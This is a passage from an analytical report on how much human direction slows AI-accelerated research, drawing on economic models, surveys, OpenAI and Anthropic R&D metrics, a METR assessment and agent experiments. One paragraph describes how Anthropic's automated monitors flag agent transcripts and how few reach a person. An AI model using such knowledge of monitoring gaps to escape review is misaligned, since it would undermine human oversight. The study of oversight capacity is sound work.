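Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with cars and drivers. They call them substitutes if more of one can replace some of the other, as with coal and gas in electricity generation. If directing research and carrying it out are complements, the slower one limits the pace of research. If they are substitutes, a laboratory can make up for poorly chosen questions by running far more experiments.

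Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this to research by combining the output of many tasks in one formula. With only two equally important inputs, direction D and execution X, it becomes:

Progress = (½D^θ + ½X^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) measures how easily one input replaces the other. At θ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average, and the inputs are perfect substitutes. At θ = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the square root of the product of D and X. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is how Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a system's parts. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress comes to depend only on the smaller input.

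Suppose direction (D) and execution (X) both start at 1. One laboratory keeps people choosing the questions, so its direction stays at 1, but waiting for them limits its execution to 10. A rival lets machines choose, which raises its execution to 100, but its questions are half as good, so its direction falls to 0.5.

| θ | People choose (D = 1, X = 10) | Machines choose (D = 0.5, X = 100) |
|---|---|---|
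| 1 | 5.5 | 50.3 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| minus infinity | 1.0 | 0.5 |

At θ = 1, the rival is about nine times as fast as the laboratory that kept people. At θ = −1, the rival's weaker questions cancel out its hundredfold gain in execution, and the laboratory that kept people is nearly twice as fast. The two are equally fast at a θ of about −0.3. The numbers are invented, but they show that people who agree on how fast machines are and how good their questions are can still disagree about how much human direction slows research, if they assume different values of θ.

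Jones assumes that θ is below zero. The main evidence is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found a negative θ in all of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields it covered, with a median of about −1. The study estimated θ from differences among human researchers, so applying the figure to people who direct and machines that execute is an extrapolation. Jones defends it by arguing that the same principles apply.

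Jones also appeals to the history of computing. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This rules out perfect substitutes but is less decisive about intermediate values of θ. If calculation carried 1% of the weight in economic research, a billionfold improvement at θ = 0 would raise progress by only 23%.

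Even at θ = −1, how much a bottleneck slows research depends on how much of the work people keep. In one of Jones's examples, a third of research spending already goes on things other than labour, and machines become infinitely good at everything they do. Progress is then at most four times faster if machines take over a quarter of the tasks that people now perform, and at most 225 times faster if they take over 90%.

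At θ = −1, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/h², where h is the share of the original spending that went on the tasks people keep. If every day of the invented project costs the same, problem-setting and review account for 8% of spending, and the limit is about 156, compared with 12.5 under Amdahl's law.

The difference arises because Jones assumes that a laboratory moves its budget to wherever the work is slowest. Once execution costs almost nothing, the whole budget can go on choosing and checking, which pays for 12.5 times as many people. In the formula, they get through the eight days of work 12.5 times as fast, which raises the limit from 12.5 to about 156 (12.5 times 12.5). That may be reasonable for review, if twelve people can each check part of a result. It is much less reasonable for a series of questions in which each depends on the last answer, because twelve people can't think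 about the fourth question until somebody has settled the third. If all eight days were like that, the extra people would not speed up the work and the limit would go back to 12.5.

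## The case that experiments, computing power and institutions set the pace

The limits calculated so far mostly assume that machines can make execution almost instant. Much of it is slower, because cells need time to grow, large AI models need time to train, and ethics committees meet on their own schedules. Someone who thinks these steps set the pace can agree with Liang that human judgment is hard to speed up and still conclude that it adds little delay, because the answer would have had to wait for these steps anyway.

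### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, offer the broadest evidence for this view. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, combined three sources. The first was a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. Software removed interactions that were unrelated to work or came from education, kept those from occupations in which research is concentrated, and then separated the scientists in those occupations from everyone else. The second was an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather. The third was a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

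Most of the evidence about delay comes from the survey. Nearly half of the researchers use AI every day, and on average they report saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

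Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cites Codreanu's figures that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters.

Hall also points out that the team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. Such people probably generate more hypotheses than their colleagues and run out of laboratory time sooner, so 41% may be too high for scientists in general. The answers are also impressions of two years of change, so they suggest where work is piling up but don't measure how long results are delayed.

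"Downstream" also covers more than laboratory work. Gamble (2026), who interviewed Codreanu, reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of participants placed their constraint in physical experiments or data collection, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Many others were constrained by something else. Checking also differs by field. In mathematics and programming, a person checks the proof or code unless software can do it. In the life sciences, where researchers reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation, checking usually means laboratory testing. The same survey answer can therefore support Liang in one field and the view that experiments set the pace in another.

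Two other sources suggest that AI has so far mainly sped up work away from the bench. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, though chat logs would show little bench work in any case. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 Pistoia Alliance poll of 300 industry leaders, in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals.

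### Why testing lags behind

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas plentiful and easy to produce, but showing that an idea is wrong still takes equipment, staff and time. The essay adds that many scientists already struggle to get time in the facilities they need, and that a surge in new hypotheses will lengthen the queue.

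José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads. They found that some of these bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Before the team published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Penadés could recognise the right answer because his laboratory had already done the experiments. A scientist without them would have had five ideas to test. He thinks having the idea earlier would have saved years, but Google DeepMind doesn't report how much of the decade went on finding the idea and how much on testing it.

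A newer case shows how limited time and money can rule out ideas. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes the work of Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts. She asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that is out of control in most cancers. She and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting its understanding of the question. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one. Weeks later she repeated the request, adding the deadlines and budget of a doctorate, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. If its judgment was sound, the hour of human steering was small next to the time and money needed to test any idea it could produce.

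Google DeepMind has an interest in this diagnosis because it is investing in automated laboratories and asks governments to fund more of them. But it also promotes the idea of faster science, and admitting that "the lab sets the pace" for much of science does little to help with that. Its head, Demis Hassabis, expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026).

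### The invented project with an experiment in it

Suppose 30 of the invented project's 92 days of execution are an experiment that nobody can speed up, such as waiting for cells to respond to a drug. Machines do the other 62 days of work 100 times faster, and people still take eight days to choose the question and review the answer. The project then takes 38.6 days (8 + 30 + 0.62). If machines also did the human steps 100 times faster, it would take 30.7 days. Keeping people in those steps therefore adds 7.9 days, or 26%.

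The table shows how this changes with the length of the experiment.

| Days of fixed experiment | People choose and review | Machines do both | Added by keeping people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 days | 1.0 days | 792% |
| 10 | 18.8 days | 10.9 days | 73% |
| 30 | 38.6 days | 30.7 days | 26% |
| 60 | 68.3 days | 60.4 days | 13% |

People add 7.9 days to the project in every row. That makes a project with no experiment almost nine times as long but makes little difference to one with a 60-day experiment. If machines did the review and people only chose the question, the project with the 30-day experiment would take 33.7 days, 10% longer than with no people.

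Having a scientist choose the questions can slow a laboratory even less when the measure is how many projects it finishes. If the laboratory can run only one experiment of 30 working days at a time, it can finish at most about eight projects in a year of 250 working days, whoever chooses the questions. A scientist who chooses the next question while the current experiment runs has 30 days to do eight days of work, so she doesn't delay the next experiment. Her time would become the limit only if the laboratory ran about four of these experiments at once.

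This works only if she can choose the next question before seeing the last result. If she needs that result first, the bench stands empty while she reviews it and thinks, and the laboratory finishes 6.5 projects a year, compared with 8.1 if machines did everything.

### Biology and the institutions around it

Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed how much AI has sped up individual research tasks in biomedicine and related fields. They estimate that current systems could make both thinking and laboratory work about twice as fast. The 100-fold and 25-fold gains in their imagined project assume future systems. Published speed-ups range from 1.7 times to as much as 300 times. The smallest came from a robotic system that made 20 chemical compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by manual methods. The largest came from an agent that wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, 75 to 300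 times faster than human editors, who take 10 to 40 hours.

The largest reported speedups are for single tasks, and most of the gain disappears over a whole project. One cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers, claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months. By its own account, the average time to publication fell only from 1.96 years to one year. Hebenstreit and colleagues use a hypothetical 36-month project. If thinking becomes 100 times faster and laboratory work does not speed up, the project still takes 12.2 months, so it is only about three times faster.

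They also asked their eight senior biomedical researchers which factors would limit the acceleration. All eight rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six rated it major or crucial. A majority rated human strategic direction as a minor or insignificant limit. This is the most direct expert judgment available on how much human direction would limit the acceleration, and it favours the view that other factors set the pace.

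It is also the opinion of eight people, each looking back on a project they had led that was published in a high-impact journal. Their choice of question had paid off, so they had little reason to remember it as an obstacle. Seven of the eight also thought that a 100-fold speed-up was an overestimate for hypothesis generation. They probably saw this step as hard to speed up but too short to matter. But its share of a project's time grows as everything else gets faster, and they were judging from projects that lasted for years.

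Institutions also add delays. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval, and an average of 199 days from preprint (the version posted before a journal accepts the paper) to publication. Either delay is far longer than the three days of problem-setting in the invented project. The experts found large speed-ups more plausible for these steps than for laboratory work. Four of the seven who answered found a 100-fold speed-up of ethics approval plausible.

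However, much institutional delay consists of people making decisions. An ethics committee decides whether a study may go ahead, and a journal's reviewers decide whether its result is sound. Funding decisions also affect which questions researchers work on. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, by a neuroscientist at a biomedical research university, describes researchers who propose safe projects because they must win grants with success rates of around 10% and get results before a tenure committee judges them. In a Pew survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 69% said the focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research.

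A grant panel therefore helps choose the questions. The scientist may need three days to settle on hers, but she can't start until the panel agrees, and nine times out of ten it doesn't. People who say that human choice of questions adds little delay because institutions set the pace are counting only the scientist's part of the choice. Funders could shorten the panel's part without handing any of it to a machine, for example by deciding sooner or by giving laboratories money that isn't tied to one question.

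### Computing power in AI research

Research on AI itself needs no cells or patients, but its experiments need computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which AI has replaced every human employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking and coding by 900, while the supply of computing power for experiments keeps growing only at its recent rate.

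The researchers guessed that AI progress would go two to 20 times faster. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computers. By Amdahl's law, a 900-fold gain that yields a speed-up of two to 20 implies that 5% to 50% of the work stays at its old speed.

The relative delay from keeping people involved varies widely across that range. If computing power limited the invented project to a twofold speed-up, it would take 50 days, and eight days of human work would add 16%. If the project could go 20 times faster, it would take five days, and the same eight days would add 160%. The researchers stressed how uncertain they were, so any claim that scarce computing power keeps the relative delay from human direction small is uncertain too.

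Smaller experiments save computing power, but some techniques work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which improves GPT-3 or GPT-4 but might do nothing for their much smaller predecessors. Experimenting on a small model made sense for Karpathy's agent because the improvements carried over to a larger one. When improvements don't carry over, the laboratory has to pay for the large run.

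Forethought found its five researchers through its authors' professional networks and interviewed them in March 2024, when coding agents were far weaker than they are now. Their main point doesn't depend on how good agents are, since it concerns what would happen if AI did all the thinking. The assumption about computing power is more doubtful. Several of the researchers expected companies to use the extra labour to get more computing power, by designing better chips or earning the money to buy them, whereas biologists can't use extra labour in this way to make cells divide faster.

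### Four fields compared

The table sets out what limits research in four fields once machines do most of the thinking and coding.

| Field | What tests an answer | What sets the pace | Relative cost of people choosing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof, which software can check if it is in a formal language | People absorbing results and choosing problems | Highest |
| Machine-learning research | Training a model and measuring it | Computing power, especially for large runs | High for small runs, low for large ones |
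| Laboratory biology | Experiments on cells, tissues or animals | Growth times, equipment and skilled staff | Low, unless robots shorten the experiments |
| Clinical research | Studies of patients or volunteers | Approval, sampling and follow-up | Lowest |

In mathematics, almost nothing has to happen between proposing a proof and testing it. Some mathematicians already complain about long machine-made proofs, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind warns of "proof indigestion". His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next. The view that a slower step follows the human one explains little in mathematics, because people are the slow step.

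Clinical research is at the other extreme. One of Hebenstreit and colleagues' experts had studied the effect of a treatment three months after patients received it, a wait that no machine can shorten. Another said that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. Spending two more weeks choosing the question for a study like these would probably delay it less than ethics committee review does.

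Laboratory biology varies more than its table row suggests. In Robin's search for an eye drug, a single test took an afternoon, but the whole project took two and a half months. Much of that time presumably went on preparing cells, ordering materials and waiting for somebody to be free. Robots could take over some of that.

### If robots take over the laboratory

Companies are trying to remove the physical limit by automating lab work. According to R&D World, Ginkgo Bioworks launched a Cloud Lab in March 2026 where scientists describe an experiment in plain language and an agent immediately quotes a price for running it on a fleet of machines. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory in which robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock while biologists design the experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a platform that isolates 2,000 microbial colonies an hour, more than 20 times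 the manual rate.

The gains are harder to get outside such repetitive work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation mostly covers some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for many scientists. In one protein-engineering project, a job that normally takes six to 12 months still took six months, including shipping delays. The researchers thought continuous operation could cut it to one or two weeks.

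Simulation might replace some experiments. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, which are meant to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes without a wet-lab experiment. Developers need experimental data to train these models, and Hall notes that this data gets harder to find as experiments become more complex.

If these efforts succeed, human direction will lengthen projects by a larger percentage. Suppose robots do 20 of the invented project's 30 experiment days 25 times faster, and the cells still need the other ten. The project then takes 19.4 days with people choosing and reviewing, and 11.5 without them. The human steps add 69% to its length, up from 26% before the robots. The argument that experiments take long enough to make the human delay relatively small is therefore weakest in the fields where automation works best. It could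 weaken within a few years in parts of chemistry and microbiology while still holding for studies that follow patients for months.

### Choosing from a long queue

The second reply is that because experiments are slow, it matters a great deal which hypotheses are tested. A laboratory can test only a few of its hypotheses, and a bad choice wastes a lot of time.

Suppose one in ten hypotheses in a queue is right, and each takes 30 days to test. A laboratory that picks at random and tests one at a time needs ten tests on average to find a right one, or 300 days. If a scientist spends three days thinking before each test and raises the odds to one in five, she needs an average of five tests of 33 days each, including her thinking, or 165 days. Her thinking saves time if it raises the odds from 10% to just over 11%. If each test took only a third of a day, the laboratory could try ten hypotheses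 in about the time she needs to think about one, so picking at random would be faster.

Slow experiments therefore make the time people take to choose less important and the quality of the choice more important. A machine that chose as well as the scientist would save at most three days in every 33. One that chose better could save months, and one that chose worse could waste them, so how well people and machines choose matters more here than how fast they do it.

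The five AI researchers disagreed about how much there is to gain from choosing experiments better. One argued that people are already good at choosing them and that noise in the data limits how good anyone can get. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that machines might find more of them.

Codreanu told Gamble that he is optimistic about AI helping laboratories set priorities, for instance by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. Somebody still has to decide how much each criterion should count. An expensive experiment with uncertain prospects may be worth far more than an easy one that adds little to what is already known. About half of the surveyed scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, which suggests that feasibility is already being favored over the other criteria.

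How much the choice matters also depends on the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, which the survey didn't examine. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. If most were right and about equally useful, it would hardly matter which one a laboratory tested first. If one in 100 were right, a laboratory picking at random would need 100 tests on average to find a correct one, or more than eight years of 30-day experiments run back to back.

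## How much human direction AI research needs today

The calculations so far are for an invented project in which people spend three days choosing the question and five reviewing the answer. Real figures are harder to find, and the fullest come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that use AI to build AI. Each published measurements of its own research in September 2026, mostly of what the AI did, but neither reported how many hours people spent directing it. Any estimate of people's share of the work must therefore rely on indirect evidence and on a few projects whose reports describe who did what.

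### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated research intern, by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

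By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The total includes agents running at the same time and subagents started by other agents. Until June, the agents' combined running time was less than the staff's combined working time.

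Running time is a poor measure of how much direction the agents need. The 3.1 agent-workdays equal 31 days of human work if the agents work ten times as fast as people, but only 3.1 if they work at a human pace. The invented project's 11.5 days of execution for each human day fall between those two estimates. OpenAI doesn't report how fast its agents work. The human workday in the ratio also covers everything a researcher does, including meetings and writing, and OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers.

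OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using six phases from the research organisation Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Every type of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' text. This fits the company's statement that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence because a decision takes few words. If an agent abandoned one experiment in a single sentence and then wrote 10,000 lines of code for another, almost none of its output would count as planning, even though it had chosen what to work on.

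In OpenAI's study of tasks that researchers gave to agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers six months, and an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded.

OpenAI doesn't say how many interventions there were or how long they took, but a rough estimate is possible. If interventions come at random and slightly more than half of the tasks have at least one, the average is about 0.7 per task. Suppose a typical task takes six hours and the same rate applies to all 92 days of execution in the invented project, in addition to its eight days of problem-setting and review.

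| Each intervention takes | Steering as a share of the task | Steering in the invented project | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% | 1.8 days | 10.2 |
| 30 minutes | 6% | 5.3 days | 7.5 |
| 1 hour | 12% | 10.6 days | 5.4 |

Without steering, the limit was 12.5. Ten-minute corrections lower it only a little, but hour-long corrections more than halve it and take more time than problem-setting and review combined. The delay grows further if an agent stops and waits for someone to notice it needs help.

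The real rate could be higher than OpenAI's figure because the study left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. These probably include many where success is hard to define and people have to step in often. The study also doesn't report how much help the failed tasks received.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

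Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, including roughly 65% at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. None of the measured work reached AL5, where a system would both find and solve the problem itself.

Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. Those models might overrate a model's contribution, and the records may leave out conversations in which researchers decided what to do. Even perfect ratings would not give the human share of the work, because the index would count an AL4 task the same whether it needed two minutes of supervision or two hours.

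The part of Anthropic's human work that Drexler calls monitoring does look small. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Automated systems check their actions before execution and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If each case took an hour, reviewing them would occupy little more than one employee. Fifty cases a week may not be enough to catch what matters, but monitoring on this scale doesn't slow research much.

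### Who makes the decisions

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), another Anthropic study, comes closer to counting human decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classed them as planning, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, or execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

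In this report's terms, planning covers both problem-setting and part of steering, since the choice of approach often comes after the work has started. People made most of the planning decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Closer human control therefore went with more frequent human input, though the sessions may also have involved different kinds of task.

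Users whom the model rated as experts at the task got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. When sessions ran into trouble, experts ended 15% of them with a success confirmed in the record, such as a passing test, compared with 4% for novices. These differences could be partly circular, because the model judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

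These people were mostly writing software, analysing data or preparing documents, so the 70% may not apply to research. By Liang's argument, the figure would be higher for research aimed at something new, because the agent can guess less of what the person wants.

### An outside look at Anthropic

METR, the organisation that ran the programming trial described earlier, examined Anthropic's research from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. Researchers used the models mainly as assistants and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, remained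 in control of the process, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

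If the twelvefold figure were right, though, Amdahl's formula would give a rough idea of how much research work has not sped up. If a company's staff do part of the work 12 times faster and its research as a whole goes twice as fast, about 45% of the work is still done at the old speed. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup, that share runs from about three-quarters down to about a quarter. The calculation is crude because METR estimates how fast models improve on well-defined tasks, which may differ from how fast projects finish. The slow part could be waiting for computers, reviewing code or deciding what to try next.

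The published report can't separate these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. His reply is reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

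### What direction costs in money

In OpenAI's figures, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, spent more than $600 a day on inference, the computing a model does when it answers. At the 90th percentile, spending was more than $7,000 a day. The median was up from $14 a day in late March, according to Tunguz, an investor who analysed the figures on his blog.

OpenAI doesn't publish what a researcher's day costs. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, and $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. In each case, the researcher is the larger expense only if she costs her employer more than that. The table gives her share of the combined bill for three assumed costs.

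| Researcher's daily cost (assumed) | Her share, median spending | Her share, 90th-percentile spending |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 ($250,000 a year) | 63% | 13% |
| $2,000 ($500,000 a year) | 77% | 22% |
| $4,000 ($1 million a year) | 87% | 36% |

The typical researcher probably still costs more than the agents she uses. Among the heaviest users, the agents cost more unless the researcher is paid extremely well. Both columns overstate the cost of direction, because researchers don't spend the whole day directing agents. If a researcher spent a quarter of a $2,000 day on it, her direction would cost $500, slightly less than the median inference bill and a fourteenth of the larger one.

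OpenAI valued inference at the prices its customers pay, which are presumably above its own costs, so the human share is larger than the table shows. But the bill leaves out the computers that run the experiments, and including them would make the human share smaller.

Careful human direction becomes more cost-effective as spending on machines rises. An hour of a $2,000-a-day researcher's time costs $250. To pay for itself, an hour she spends thinking before the agents start has to prevent the waste of about 42% of the day's inference at median spending, but less than 4% at the 90th percentile. Someone who runs $7,000 worth of agents a day saves money by slowing down to check that they have the right question, as long as time matters less than money.

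### Six days with almost no steering

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to testing what happens when people set a question and then leave AI agents to answer it. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. Because neither paper was public, the agents couldn't look up the answers.

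The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, helped set the budgets, and graded the finished papers as if reviewing them for the conference. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for inference, separate credit for computing, and full web access. It could start subagents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

People intervened three times, to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions changed the research itself. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

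The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The problems came from decisions that fall between choosing the question and doing the engineering. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' initial ones, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Their own review process raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats in response but kept the same approach.

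Kirgis and colleagues ran no version in which the authors could intervene, so their results show that the agents needed steering but not how much. An experienced supervisor reading the logs on the first evening might have noticed that the tests were too small to rule anything out. If an hour of her time had been enough to rescue the project, the human share would be tiny, but she might have had to come back every few hours for six days. Researchers could measure this directly by giving the same questions to agents under a supervisor who may spend one hour, five hours or 20.

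Two papers and five runs are a small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. One author objected that testing a few unsuccessful signals doesn't show that no signal works, and this objection doesn't depend on either fact about the graders. A run on one of the questions with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may need less help.

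Human attention was the expensive part of this project. The two agents used about 40% or less of their inference budgets, so each paper cost roughly $1,000 to $1,200 in inference, plus the computing for experiments. Detailed grading takes an expert days, and at $2,000 a day, even one day would cost more than a paper's inference.

### Where the score came with the question

Agents do much better at research when people supply a measure of success along with the question, as Karpathy did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another case, in which nine Claude agents worked on one research problem for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They closed 97% of the gap they were targeting, while two researchers had closed 23% in a week.

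That works out at $22.50 an hour for each agent. If the two researchers worked ten days between them, they would have cost as much as the agents at a salary of $1,800 a day, and the agents got much further for the money. The $18,000 presumably excludes the time people spent finding the problem and deciding how to score it. Nobody has published the cost of that time, which is the part that matters here.

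Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified metrics. If it is mostly improving metrics, companies already need little human steering, and people mainly contribute by choosing what to measure. If the important advances come from open-ended research, the agents' record on the two papers is a better guide to how much human direction is needed.

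### Biology, where people still do the experiments

The biological projects described earlier fall between these extremes. With Robin, people set the problem only by naming a disease, but they steered the project throughout.

The MYC project shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Two researchers spent an hour correcting Co-Scientist before it went through 700 papers overnight. At half an hour a paper, a person would have needed about 350 hours to read them, so the correction took less than 1% of the reading time they avoided. But the original question left out the constraints that mattered most, the doctoral student's deadline and budget. When she added them weeks later, they ruled out every strategy, so any laboratory work done in the meantime on the strategy that had survived until then could have been wasted.

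Penadés probably needed little time to write down his puzzle about drug-resistant bacteria, but it took a microbiologist with years of work on the subject to know that this was the puzzle worth describing. The two days that Co-Scientist spent on it don't include those years.

### Choosing compared with correcting

Across these projects, stating the question takes minutes or hours. For a task that would take a person weeks, that is well under 1% of the original time, compared with three days in a hundred for the invented project. Steering takes more, perhaps 2% to 12% for tasks of four to eight hours based on OpenAI's intervention rate, but that range rests entirely on a guess about how long each intervention lasts. The failures on the two NeurIPS questions suggest that longer and less defined projects need more steering, which current agents can't supply for themselves.

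This favours Drexler on problem-setting and Liang on steering. It also leaves out the time it takes to find a good question. The two NeurIPS questions had already led to papers that researchers thought worth submitting to a top conference, and nobody counted the ideas they had tried and given up. A scientist might spend two months on problem-setting, reading, talking to colleagues and abandoning weak ideas, before she takes a minute to write an agent one sentence. In the invented project, replacing three days with those 40 working days would raise the human total from eight days to 45. The original project would then have lasted 137 days, and the highest possible speed-up would be about 3.

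Companies could measure how much human direction AI research needs if they recorded when work on a question began and which questions they dropped. At present, outsiders depend on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET wants better access to such data.

OpenAI also treats choosing research questions as a later step in its plans. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wants to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* ranks AI abilities from carrying out specified tasks up to deciding which problems are worth working on.

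## Whether checking grows as fast as output

A scientist who is slow to choose a question need not slow research much, because she chooses once and the machines then work on the answer for a long time. Slow review is a bigger problem for the view that human direction slows research only a little, because the amount of checking may grow with the output.

In the larger version of the invented project, 920 days of execution were done 100 times faster. The whole project went 54 times faster when review stayed at five days, and about 16 times faster when review grew tenfold, to 50 days. The table also includes a middle case, in which review grows with the square root of output, and a project with 100 times the original execution.

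| How review grows | Speed-up with ten times the execution | Speed-up with a hundred times the execution |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 54 | 92 |
| With the square root of output | 34 | 64 |
| In proportion to output | 15.6 | 16.3 |

The speed-up also depends on how long each review takes. If every 92 days of execution needed one day of review instead of five, the speed-up in a very large project could reach about 48-fold, compared with about 16-fold.

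Mathematics offers the best evidence on both points. Experts usually agree eventually about whether a proof is right, software can check some proofs completely, and AI systems now produce far more claimed results than mathematicians can read.

### 700 open problems

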